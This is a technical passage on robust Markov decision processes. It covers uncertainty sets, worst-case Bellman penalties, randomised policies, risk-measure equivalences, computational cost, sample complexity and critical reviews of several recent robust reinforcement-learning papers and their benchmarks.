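The penalty is the same for every action and every state, so it can stand outside the maximum. Let $v_0$ be the nominal optimal values and try $v=v_0-c$ for some constant $c$. Subtracting a constant does not change the spread, so the right-hand side becomes $v_0(s)-\gamma c-\alpha-\gamma\beta\,\kappa_q(v_0)$. This equals $v_0(s)-c$ when

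$$c=\frac{\alpha+\gamma\beta\,\kappa_q(v_0)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The robust Bellman operator is a contraction, so the solution is unique. Lowering all future values by $c$ lowers every action's value by $\gamma c$, so the best actions in each state stay the same. The nominal optimal policy is therefore also robust optimal. A designer who uses such an uncertainty set learns what return the policy guarantees but gets no new policy.

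Any penalty that is equal for all state-action pairs would leave the policy unchanged. The zero-sum condition, which replaces the norm with the spread, affects only the size of $c$. If Derman and colleagues' penalty $\gamma\beta\lVert v\rVert_2$ applies equally to every pair, it overstates the loss but leads to the same policy, provided the penalised equation has a solution.

The result guarantees only that the best policy remains the best. The value of a fixed policy $\pi$ falls by $(\alpha+\gamma\beta\,\kappa_q(v^\pi))/(1-\gamma)$, which depends on the spread of that policy's own values, so two suboptimal policies can swap ranks.

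Several ordinary features of a problem break the invariance:

- The limits differ between actions. Suppose the limit on each reward is $3/\sqrt N$ after $N$ trips, and the agent has crossed the bridge 16 times and used the road 400 times. The worst cases are 8.75 for the bridge and 8.85 for the road, so the agent takes the road. Kumar and colleagues point out that the same formula with a plus sign suits an agent that wants to explore, and that agent would take the bridge.
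- The limits differ between states. If the state beyond the bridge has a robust value of 9.4 because the agent knows little about it, the bridge is worth only 8.93.
- The worst change is impossible after some actions. The road never leads to the state worth 10, so the adversary can take probability only from the state worth 9. With a total variation limit above 0.5, this is enough to make the agent prefer the road.
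- The designer rules out some transitions. The spread then covers only the states that an action can reach. It is zero for the road, and the agent leaves the bridge as soon as the limit exceeds 0.05.
- The limit depends on the nominal probabilities. With a bound of 0.105 on the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\Vert P)$, the adversary can make the road fail 10 per cent of the time, but it can also raise the bridge's chance of a fall from 5 to 21 per cent. The worst cases are 8.1 and 7.9, so the agent takes the road, although both paths can now end in a fall.
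- The reward depends on the next state. The outcomes of two actions can then differ in spread even when the values of the states do not.
- Several actions or states share one limit, so the harm to one action depends on how often the agent takes the others.

Under contamination, the adversary chooses the next state freely with probability $R$. This multiplies the average value of the next state by $1-R$ and adds $R$ times the lowest value in the model. The added term is the same everywhere, so the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for a discount factor of $\gamma(1-R)$. The lower discount factor makes the agent more short-sighted, but not always more careful. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=0.2$, the discount factor is 0.72, and the agent prefers a reward of 8 now to a reward of 10 at the next step. At the fork, where the rewards on both paths come later, the ranking of the two paths stays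 the same for every $R$ below 1.

### When the agent should act at random

Randomising helps the agent only if the adversary must choose before it sees the agent's action. Grand-Clément relates the two kinds of rectangular set to two kinds of game. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the agent loses nothing by announcing its action before the adversary moves. With an s-rectangular set, the two move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

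In the first game, the agent can do as well with a deterministic policy as with a randomized one. Grand-Clément shows that this holds for transition uncertainty even if the set of possible transition probabilities is not convex, as long as it is closed and bounded. The worst transition probabilities for an action do not depend on how often the agent takes it, so the adversary gains nothing from knowing the policy.

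For the second game, suppose that strong wind makes the bridge dangerous and heavy rain floods the road, but that the two never reach full strength together. A number $t$ between 0 and 1 describes the weather. The bridge fails with probability $0.05+0.2t$ and the road with probability $0.2(1-t)$, and either failure leaves the agent with 0. An agent that always takes the bridge guarantees an expected return of 7.5, and one that always takes the road guarantees 7.2. An agent that takes the bridge about 47 per cent of the time has an expected return of 8.29 in any weather.

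Grand-Clément also shows that the agent needs to mix at most d + 1 actions in each state, where d is the dimension of the set of possible transition probabilities. Here one number describes the weather, so d is 1 and the agent needs to mix at most two paths, however many it can choose from.

For limits in a $p$-norm that the actions of a state share, Kumar and colleagues find the policy exactly. Write $\sigma=\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\kappa_q(v)$ for the combined size of the uncertainty, and $Q(a)$ for the value of action $a$ under the nominal model, with robust values afterwards. The agent maximises

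$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\sigma\lVert\pi\rVert_q .$$

At the best policy, every action it uses has the same marginal value, $Q(a)-\sigma\big(\pi(a)/\lVert\pi\rVert_q\big)^{q-1}$. Averaging this over the policy shows that the common value is the state's robust value $V$. Since $1/(q-1)=p-1$, solving for the probabilities gives

$$\pi(a)\propto\big(Q(a)-V\big)^{p-1}\ \text{ if } Q(a)>V,\ \text{ and } \pi(a)=0\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

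The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes $V$ through

$$\sum_{a:\,Q(a)>V}\big(Q(a)-V\big)^p=\sigma^p.$$

The shape of the limit therefore determines how evenly the agent mixes. For the bridge and the road with $\sigma=1$:

| Limit within the state | Weight of each action in use | Probability of the bridge | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes ($p=1$) | equal | 50% | 8.75 |
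| Euclidean length ($p=2$) | its advantage $Q(a)-V$ | 69% | 8.59 |
| 10-norm | ninth power of its advantage | 99.8% | 8.50 |
| Largest single change ($p=\infty$) | only the best action | 100% | 8.50 |

One can also count the actions without first finding the policy. Sort them from best to worst. For $p>1$, the agent uses the $k$-th action if

$$\sum_{i<k}(Q_i-Q_k)^p<\sigma^p.$$

With the Euclidean limit, the agent would not use a third path worth 8.5, because the squared gaps between it and the two better paths sum to $1^2+0.5^2=1.25$, which is more than 1. It would use a third path worth 8.7, for which the sum is 0.73. An agent with an entropy bonus at temperature 1 would take the path worth 8.5 about 19 per cent of the time, and would still take the third path about once in 20,000 choices if it were worth 0. Kumar and colleagues count it as an advantage that their policies never take such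 useless actions.

This policy depends on reward and transition uncertainty only through their sum $\sigma$, so in this family the two adversaries produce policies of the same form. The policies differ because only the transition part of $\sigma$ shrinks as the state values get closer together. If all states are worth about the same, the transition-robust agent goes back to its best action while the reward-robust agent keeps mixing actions.

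The difference is larger for sets that are not rectangular. The next table combines results from Grand-Clément. The sets in every row are closed and bounded, and those in the last two rows are also convex. As usual, policies do not depend on the rewards the agent has received.

| Uncertainty set | Best policy if rewards change | Best policy if transitions change |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | deterministic | deterministic |
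| s-rectangular | may be random | may be random |
| Coupled | may be random and depend on the starting state | may also need memory |

For coupled transition sets, a policy that eventually stops using its memory can get close to the best worst-case return. The closer it must get, the longer it may have to use its memory.

Random policies also have a practical drawback. Grand-Clément gives the example of health care, where it is hard to explain why a patient's treatment was chosen at random. A designer can choose not to randomise and accept a lower guarantee. This lowers the guarantee by 0.09 for the traveller under the Euclidean limit and by 0.79 in the weather example.

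### The link to risk aversion

An agent may take the road because it doubts that the chance of a fall is really 5 per cent, or because it is sure of that figure and dislikes the gamble. For many adversaries, the agent solves the same problem in both cases.

A risk measure gives a random return $X$ a single score. A coherent risk measure meets four conditions. If one return is never lower than another, its score is at least as high, and adding a sure amount to a return adds that amount to its score. Multiplying a return by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number, and a weighted average of two returns scores at least the same weighted average of their scores. Grand-Clément states the standard theorem that every coherent risk measure on finitely many outcomes is a worst-case expected return over some set of probability distributions. Without the condition on multiplication,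 the adversary may choose any distribution, but a penalty that depends on its choice is added to the expected return.

| Risk measure | What the adversary may do | When the agent takes the road |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, the average of the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes | multiply any outcome's probability by up to $1/\lambda$ | $\lambda$ below 0.5 |
| Entropic risk, $-\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$ | choose any distribution, and pay $1/\theta$ times its KL divergence from the nominal one | $\theta$ above 0.14 |
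| Entropic value at risk | choose any distribution with a KL divergence of at most $-\ln\lambda$ | $\lambda$ below 0.98 |

The agent that faced a KL penalty with weight 5 is therefore the same as one that treats the nominal model as fully correct and has an entropic risk aversion of 0.2.

The equivalence has limits in both directions. A risk measure of this kind cannot depend on outcomes with zero nominal probability, so no such measure reproduces the adversary that makes a safe road fail. Against that adversary, the agent took the gamble, even though the safe road yields a certain 9 under the nominal model.

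Reward-robust agents need not avoid risk either, because the adversary's effect depends on how often the agent visits each state on average, not on how much the return varies. Suppose the adversary can change the rewards of the three destinations by a vector with Euclidean norm at most $\alpha$. If the agent always takes the road, all its visits are to one state, and the adversary can lower its expected return by $\alpha$. If it always takes the bridge, its visits are split 95 to 5 between two states, and the reduction is at most $0.951\alpha$. Robustness to this adversary therefore slightly favours the bridge, the riskier choice. An entropy bonus ignores risk, so it can make an agent's worst outcomes far worse.

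When a task has several steps, the result depends on whether the agent applies the risk measure to the total return or to each step. Suppose the agent crosses the bridge once a day for two days, collects 10 on each day it doesn't fall, and always recovers overnight. Its total return averages 9.5 in the worst 5 per cent of cases, because it almost never falls on both days. If it applies the same 5 per cent measure to each day separately, it assumes it will fall on both days and expects a total of 0.

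Applying CVaR to the total return and applying it step by step correspond to different uncertainty sets. For the total return, Grand-Clément shows that the adversary's transition probabilities may depend on the whole past, and that the product of the ratios between altered and nominal probabilities along any complete path can be at most $1/\lambda$. This shared limit couples the adversary's choices in different states. Applying CVaR step by step gives the adversary a new limit at each step, which restores rectangularity and makes the agent much more pessimistic.

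Entropic risk avoids this conflict when there is no discounting. The divergence between two distributions over paths is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so the adversary's penalty splits into one term per step. The two-day trip scores 17.2 by either method. With a discount factor below 1, the two methods agree only if the agent's risk aversion is multiplied by $\gamma$ at every step.

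### Whether robust policies are too cautious

One objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up return under likely conditions to guard against unlikely ones. If the nominal model is right, the agent with the KL penalty loses an average of 0.5 in return each time it takes the road.

A pessimistic forecast does not always produce a cautious policy. When every state-action pair has the same limit and all the kernels are valid, the forecast falls but the behaviour stays the same. Even when the forecast changes the decision, its pessimism is a poor measure of the mistake. The KL agent plans for a 28 per cent chance of a fall, but the road is the better choice once the true chance exceeds 10 per cent.

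Real over-caution often comes from a badly chosen uncertainty set. Suppose the designer thinks the bridge fails either 1 or 9 per cent of the time. The bridge is then worth 9.9 or 9.1, which is more than the road in both cases, so the KL agent is wrong to take the road. It would have taken the bridge if its set had stopped at 9 per cent.

Grand-Clément showed that if a set of transition kernels is convex, closed, bounded and s-rectangular, a robust policy is also optimal for some kernel in the set. The agent is therefore never more cautious than one that was certain of that kernel. This is a weak defence of its caution if the kernel is absurd, which it may be, because a kernel in a rectangular set can combine the worst transition probabilities of every state.

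Limiting how many states can have altered transitions removes some of these combinations. Grand-Clément describes "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" sets, in which the kernel may differ from the nominal one in at most $K$ of the states along a path. Suppose the agent travels on three days and the adversary can move 0.1 of probability, but only on the bridge. If it can do so every day, the bridge guarantees 25.5 and the road 27. If it is limited to one day, always taking the bridge guarantees 27.5, which is more than the road's 27.

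One can find the best policy for such a set by adding the number of past deviations to the state and solving the resulting rectangular problem. The agent must then observe the transition probabilities that applied at each step, not only the state it reached. Grand-Clément calls this an important limitation. The method also assumes a finite number of steps, with each state visited at most once.

When the designer has probabilities for the models, no choice of set settles the disagreement. Suppose the bridge has a three in four chance of never failing and a one in four chance of failing 20 per cent of the time. The average chance of a fall is 5 per cent, so the bridge is worth 9.5 on average. Under any set that includes both possibilities, the bridge is worth 8 in the worst case, so the agent takes the road. The road is worth 1 less than the bridge if the bridge is sound and 1 more if it is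 not. A designer who trusts the three-to-one odds and cares only about the average should take the bridge. The reason to take the road would be that the designer distrusts those odds or cannot tolerate the loss in the bad case.

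## Computing a robust policy

Planning against an adversary repeats the same two steps as ordinary planning, updating the value of every state and then improving the policy. A reward adversary with separate limits in each state adds very little computation to each update, but a transition adversary can add a great deal unless a formula gives the worst-case value.

### The work in one update

In a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, an ordinary Bellman update of one state averages $S$ next values for each of $A$ actions, which takes about $SA$ multiplications. A reward adversary with a separate limit for every state-action pair adds one subtraction per action. If the actions in a state share a limit, the agent must also find the best mixture of actions. Kumar and colleagues do this by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the state's robust value $V$. If the limit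 is on the sum of absolute changes, no search is necessary:

$$V=\max_k\ \frac{Q_1+\dots+Q_k-\sigma}{k},$$

where the action values are sorted from best to worst and $\sigma$ is the combined size of the uncertainty. For the bridge and the road, worth 9.5 and 9 with $\sigma=1$, the candidates are 8.5 and 8.75, so $V=8.75$.

A transition adversary requires a minimisation over next-state distributions for every state-action pair. Using the value spread avoids this because the spread depends only on the value function, so the agent can compute it once per sweep through the states and use the same number for every pair. A total variation limit takes only slightly more computation, since the adversary can use one sorted list of state values to decide where to take probability from for every pair.

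| Adversary | Method | Work to update one state |
|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary update | $SA$ |
| Rewards, separate limit per action | subtract the limit | $SA$ |
| Transitions, value spread | subtract a shared penalty | $SA$, plus one calculation of the spread per sweep |
| Transitions, limit on the largest single change | specialised algorithm | $SA\log S$ |
| Transitions, limit on the sum of absolute changes | specialised algorithm | $SA\log(SA)$ |
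| Transitions, linear constraints | general linear programming | grows with the cube of $S$ |

The last three rows follow Derman and colleagues, who survey earlier work and credit the specialised algorithms to Ho, Petrik, Wiesemann and Behzadian.

Robustness need not increase the number of sweeps. Chi and colleagues show that value iteration on ordinary problems needs at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{\text{initial error}}{\text{accuracy}}$ sweeps, or about 920 with $\gamma=0.99$, an initial error of 100 and an accuracy of 0.01. The same bound applies to the robust operator for valid kernels, because it shrinks errors by the same factor $\gamma$. The twice-regularised operator has a weaker guarantee, because its ball contains transition tables that are not probability distributions. With 25 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and a Euclidean transition radius of 0.01, the guaranteed factor rises from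 0.9 to 0.945, which nearly doubles the bound on the number of sweeps.

### Twice-regularised planning on a small grid

Modified policy iteration alternates between finding the best policy for the current values and applying that policy's Bellman operator $m$ times to update those values. With $m=1$ this is value iteration, and with a very large $m$ it is policy iteration. Derman and colleagues use the same algorithm with their twice-regularised Bellman operators in place of the ordinary ones.

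If each state-action pair has its own limits, the first step is still to search for the best action. For actions that share a Euclidean limit, this step has been described as a linear-time projection onto the set of action distributions. Strictly, that is true only for the version with a squared norm. If the norm is not squared, the agent also has to find the right scale, as Kumar and colleagues do.

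Derman and colleagues timed the method on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in a random cell, and only two cells give a reward, one of 1 and the other of 10. Reaching either ends the episode. The discount factor was 0.9, and every state-action pair had a reward radius of 0.001 and a transition radius of 0.00001. The robust baseline passed its inner minimisations to a black-box numerical solver. The times are averages over five runs on a laptop processor:

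| Task | Ordinary | Twice regularised | Robust, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Planning, $m=1$ | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| Planning, $m=4$ | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |

For policy evaluation, the solver took 2,740 times as long as the formula. With $m=4$, the robust planner needed 31 iterations instead of 67, but each took about 3.2 seconds instead of 1.8.

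These ratios reflect the computing time of a general-purpose solver more than the time that robustness requires. The specialised algorithms in the earlier table also find worst cases over valid distributions, and they take longer than the ordinary computation only by a logarithmic factor. A comparison with one of them would have shown how much time the penalty saves.

The two robust methods agreed on the values of the uniform policy, but the radii were too small for this to be a strong check. No state's value can exceed 10, so the norm of the 25 values is at most 50, and the transition penalty lowers a value by at most 0.005 in total. At larger transition radii, the gap between the planners' results grew. Derman and colleagues attribute this to accumulated solver errors and to their penalty not requiring probabilities to be valid. If the second explanation is right, the solver did require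 this, and the earlier agreement does not show that both methods searched the same set.

### Learning action values from experience

An agent without a model can learn action values from observed transitions. The standard method, Q-learning, moves its estimate for an action towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Derman and colleagues subtract $\alpha+\gamma\beta\lVert v\rVert_2$ from that target, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the reward and transition radii. They prove that the estimates converge to the fixed point of their penalised equation if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

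An experiment compared three versions of Q-learning on a ten-by-ten grid in which a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. One update took about 1.2 microseconds for ordinary Q-learning, 7.7 for the twice-regularised version and 30,000 for a robust version that uses a solver. The first two learned the task within 4 seconds, and the third needed more than 2 minutes. When the rover then moved in random directions more often than in training, the twice-regularised and solver-based versions both lost less reward than ordinary Q-learning.

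The penalty does not explain this result. The radii were the same for every state-action pair, so once learning has converged, the penalty is the same at every step. Because the rover always moved as intended in training, a constant penalty favors finishing sooner but not keeping away from the rocks.

The same problem affects their larger tests, which used a neural network to estimate the action values in three standard control tasks. Cartpole gives a reward of 1 for every step that a pole stays upright, while Acrobot and Mountaincar give a reward of -1 for every step until the agent reaches a goal. A small fixed penalty per step reduces the reward for staying upright or increases the penalty for delay, and neither change alters the ranking of policies. Yet the regularised agents did better than ordinary ones when the experimenters changed any physical parameter except the mass of the pole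 in Cartpole, either for whole episodes or abruptly after 20 steps. In Mountaincar the regularised agents also learned the unchanged task better, which suggests that the penalty helped training.

With a neural network, the time saving was smaller. An update took about 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary agent, 0.8 for the regularised agent and 7.6 for the agent that used a solver. The regularised agent estimates the norm of the value function from a random batch of stored states. Because the formula sums the squared values instead of averaging them, doubling the batch size raises the penalty by about 40 per cent at the same nominal radius.

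### Policy gradients and the states they need

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises the return fastest. As with a shared reward budget, the gradient of the worst-case return is the ordinary policy gradient with the worst model held fixed, provided that this model is unique:

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\sum_s d_{P^*}(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

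Here $Q^*$ is the action value under the worst model, $P^*$ is that model's kernel, and $d_{P^*}(s)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$ under $P^*$.

When only the rewards are uncertain, $P^*$ is the nominal kernel. The agent can therefore sample from its usual simulator and correct the rewards. For a Euclidean limit $\alpha_s$ in each state, Derman and colleagues derive

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu^\pi}\Big[\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)\Big(q(s,a)-\alpha_s\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2}\Big)\Big],$$

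where $q$ combines the nominal reward with the robust value of the next state, and the last term is the worst cut in reward. The agent never has to simulate an altered world.

When transitions are uncertain, samples from the nominal kernel have the wrong state distribution for the policy gradient. The penalty formula also shows this. The transition penalty depends on $v$, which changes with the policy, so the gradient includes the penalty's derivative. The derivative of $-\beta\kappa_q(v)$ with respect to the next-state values is the adversary's worst change to the kernel, and adding it to the nominal kernel gives $P^*$. An algorithm that treats the penalty as a constant omits this term and moves in a different direction from the gradient.

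In the falling example, nominal samples never include the worthless state, so they contain no information about whether to climb out. Under the worst kernel, an agent that stays down makes 49.7 of its 100 discounted visits to that state, so a gradient step makes climbing out more likely. Reweighting the nominal samples would not help, because they contain no visits to that state to reweight.

For some uncertainty sets, the worst transition kernel is easy to sample. One example is Wang and Zou's contamination set, for which they derived a robust policy gradient in 2022. An experimenter can sample its worst kernel by moving the simulation to the lowest-valued state with probability $R$ at each step, if the simulator can start from any state. For other sets, earlier methods ran several simulators and trained on the worst outcome, so they can handle only a finite list of models.

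Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a robust performance difference lemma to describe the required visits. The lemma states that the gain from replacing a policy $\pi$ with $\pi'$ equals the robust advantages of the new actions, averaged over the states that $\pi'$ visits under its own worst kernel. In general this average is only a lower bound on the gain, because the adversary may change its choice when the policy changes. Suppose the adversary can send the agent either to a state worth 1 or to one worth 0, and the new policy raises the second value to 2. The worst case improves from 0 to 1, but the average is 0 because the adversary now picks the first state, where the agent acts as before.

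### When the adversary's choices are coupled

Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that transition-robust problems are NP-hard for general coupled sets. No known algorithm solves all of these problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists.

A small construction based on the satisfiability problem shows how the difficulty arises. The problem is to make each of several variables true or false so that every clause, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", contains at least one true part. The construction is a process that picks a clause at random and passes through three states, one for each part of the clause. The adversary chooses a number between 0 and 1 for every variable. In the state for $x_1$, the process falls into a worthless state with probability $x_1$, and in the state for "not $x_2$", it does so with probability $1-x_2$.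 If it survives all three, the agent receives a reward of 1.

The adversary can reduce the return to zero only if every clause has a literal that is certain to stop the process, which is possible exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied together. Computing the worst-case return therefore solves the satisfiability problem, even though the agent has no decisions to make and the set of kernels is a convex polytope. If every state had its own copy of each variable, the set would be rectangular, and the adversary could stop the process in every state because it could choose each copy's value separately.

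The difficulty comes from multiplying the survival probabilities along a path. If the same shared parameters changed only the rewards, the return would be linear in each parameter, which is why coupled reward sets with a simple shape remain tractable.

Some coupled transition sets avoid the problem. Goyal and Grand-Clément studied kernels built from a few shared factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_i u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

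The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known and nonnegative, and the adversary chooses each distribution $w_i$ from its own set. For example, we might know the mixture of ice and gravel at each place a vehicle drives, but not exactly how the vehicle will slide on either. The same ice appears in many places, so the adversary's choices are coupled across states. But for given state values, the version of ice with the lowest average next value is the worst one wherever ice occurs. The adversary therefore never has to accept a better outcome in one state to cause a worse one in another, and a deterministic policy is optimal. The "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" sets introduced by Mannor, Mebel and Xu are another tractable case.

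### How many samples a robust policy needs

So far the nominal kernel has been known. Researchers who study how many samples an agent needs to learn it often assume a simulator that returns an independent next state for any state-action pair. The agent draws $N$ samples for each pair, uses the observed frequencies as its nominal kernel and plans with them. A transition adversary changes what the agent has to estimate, because its worst choice depends on the nominal probabilities, but a reward adversary does not when the limits on the rewards are known and apply state by state, because the penalty is then a known function of the policy.

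For ordinary discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best needs about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples per pair, apart from constants and logarithms. Shi, Li and colleagues compared this in 2023 with two transition-robust problems. For a total variation limit $\sigma$ on every pair and small $\varepsilon$, the requirement is about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\max(1-\gamma,\sigma)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

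With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$, that is a twentieth of the ordinary requirement. The adversary makes learning easier because it brings the state values closer together. From any state, it can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, so robust values can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$. In this example, the largest possible gap is 4.8, compared with 100 without an adversary, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

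The chi-squared divergence has the opposite effect. It adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the nominal probability. At a radius of about 1, the number of samples required grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is a hundred times the ordinary requirement at $\gamma=0.99$. At radius 1 the adversary can raise a rare outcome's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.01, so the robust value depends strongly on an event that is absent from 1,000 samples nine times out of ten. If the event is absent, every distribution in the estimated set gives it zero probability, which is not true of a total variation set.

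Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, settle the total variation case for the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Their bounds use the span, which measures how much an agent's total reward can depend on where it starts. Let $H_0$ be the span of the best nominal policy's values, and $H_\sigma$ the span for the robust problem. Ordinary learning needs about $H_0/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair. Robust learning needs about

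$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min(H_0,H_\sigma) & \text{if } \varepsilon \text{ is larger than about } \sigma H_0,\\[2pt] \min(H_0,H_\sigma)+\sigma H_\sigma^2 & \text{if it is smaller.}\end{cases}$$

In the first case the adversary can lower the best average reward by at most $\sigma H_0$. If the designer tolerates an error of that size, the ordinary optimal policy is already good enough. In the second case the relation between the two spans decides the cost. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and leaving out the common factor $1/\varepsilon^2$:

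| Nominal span | Robust span | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 1,005 |

Yang and colleagues prove that any combination of nominal and robust spans can occur, so robust learning may be easier or far harder than nominal learning. The rows where it is harder require unequal limits, which their model allows as long as none exceeds $\sigma$. If every state-action pair has the same limit $\sigma$, the adversary can always send the agent to the worst state with that probability, so the robust span is at most $1/\sigma$, which is 10 here. The requirement is then at most about $2/\sigma$, however large the nominal span is.

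Earlier upper bounds grew with the square of the span even without the factor $\sigma$. Yang and colleagues give one algorithm that achieves the new rate when the spans are known and another that does not need them. Their theory assumes known rewards, a finite table of states and one recurring group of states under every policy and kernel, so it does not cover neural networks.

### A ball of simulator parameters

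In continuous control, nobody can list the next states or sort them by value. Deep-learning methods therefore replace the set of kernels with something a computer can sample or differentiate. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker proposed one such method in 2022, called uncertainty-set regularisation. They describe the dynamics by a vector of parameters $w$, such as masses and friction coefficients, and let the adversary move $w$ within a ball of radius $\beta$. For a small Euclidean ball, the loss at one step is approximately

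$$\gamma\beta\,\big\lVert\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_w}[v(s')]\big\rVert_2.$$

The penalty is large where a small change in friction or mass would greatly change the value of the next state. It therefore differs between actions, so unlike a constant penalty, it can change which policy is best. When the designer does not know the shape of the ball, a second procedure constructs the shape from the value function. The tests used simulated control tasks with altered physical parameters and a four-legged robot.

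The linear approximation can fail for large changes, for example when a little more friction is harmless but a lot makes the robot fall. The penalty also does not match the set. The set is coupled because one vector $w$ governs every state, as Derman and colleagues point out, while the penalty lets the adversary choose a new $w$ at every step. They add that the paper does not prove that its penalised equation for action values is equivalent to a robust one.

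### The worst member of an ensemble

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, address offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. They train several neural networks to predict the next state and reward, and treat this ensemble as the uncertainty set. For each state-action pair, the update uses the network that gives the lowest value:

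$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\Big[\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\mu}\,e^{Q(s',a')/\tau}\Big].$$

The logarithmic term comes from a Kullback-Leibler penalty with temperature $\tau$ that keeps the policy near a reference policy $\mu$. After each round, the new policy becomes the reference. Lin and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, the worst-case return never falls between rounds and the policies approach the optimum of the unpenalized robust problem. Because the reference moves with the policy, the penalty only slows the policy's changes and does not also protect the final policy against a fixed set of altered rewards.

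The ensemble detects missing data. Suppose three networks predict next values of 10, 9 and 4 for a rarely tried action, and 7.1, 7 and 6.9 for a familiar one. The agent compares the lowest predictions, 4 and 6.9, so it prefers the familiar action even though the rare one has the higher average. The method does not detect a mistake that all the networks make. Adding networks makes the adversary stronger. For normally distributed predictions, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below it.

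Lin and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. The 18 cover three simulated robots and six kinds of data, and each was run with four random seeds. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Their method averaged 89.1. The closest competitor, PMDB, which optimises against a pessimistic distribution over dynamics models, averaged 88.2. The new method won on 11 datasets, but one of these, Walker2d with "medium-replay" data, accounts for the whole difference in the average (96.4 against 79.9). Over the other 17 datasets, the two methods' averages are equal to one decimal place. PMDB was better on five of the six HalfCheetah datasets.

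An ablation gives stronger evidence that the adversary helps. Choosing a network at random instead of the worst one lowered every score, by 1.2 to 71.9 per cent with a median of about 10, and made the results vary more between seeds. But all of these tests ran under the physics that had produced the data, so they show that pessimism helps with gaps in a dataset. Lin and colleagues report no test with altered physics.

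### An adversary with a learned temperature

Kim and Sreenath do test their method, robust adversarial policy optimisation, under altered physics. The method allows each transition distribution to change by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\epsilon$. By the earlier formula, the worst expected next value is then a maximum over a weight $\lambda$, which they write as $1/\eta$. The best $\eta$ depends on the state and action, so they train a neural network to predict it.

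The training environment is an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters, and a second adversary gives more weight to those that lead to lower values. If $h_k$ is the average value of the next states in simulator $k$, its weight is proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is its original weight. The algorithm finds $\beta$ by bisection so that the weights stay within their own Kullback-Leibler limit. The score $h_k$ covers only the next step, so it may understate the effects of a change that build up slowly. PPO trains the policy.

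The printed training rule for the temperature network mistakenly minimizes the average target, whereas the formula requires maximizing it over $\eta$. Suppose the next values are 10 and 6, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and $\epsilon=0.1$. The correct worst case is 6.00, but $\eta=0.01$ gives −3.6, and the target falls without limit as $\eta$ approaches zero. The algorithm listing then corrects each of the network's predictions by bisection, the kind of search the network was meant to avoid. If bisection always finds the right $\eta$, the predictions are unnecessary.

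The listing also collects the agent's experience in the nominal environment. Its values are pessimistic, but its visits come from the nominal kernel, while the true gradient requires visits under the worst-case kernel. Kim and Sreenath bound the difference between the worst-case visits and their approximation by terms that grow with the square roots of the two adversaries' limits, so the guarantee is informative only when both adversaries are weak.

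Their first benchmark is the two-legged Walker2d robot. They trained with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, then varied each separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times. They used five seeds and report the returns as curves. The method stayed close to PPO within the training range and did better than all four baselines outside it. Removing either adversary made the agent less robust. The version without the temperature network searched for $\eta$ directly and did worse. Kim and Sreenath attribute this to stopping the search early, which is surprising because $\eta$ is a single number and 20 halvings narrow an interval to about a millionth of its length.

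In the other benchmark, a drone carries a load on a cable and must move the load along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, and doubled the range of random forces.

| Method | Error, training range | Error, changed physics | Crashes, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with randomised physics | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
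| EPOpt (trains on the worst runs) | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL (trains against a second agent) | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

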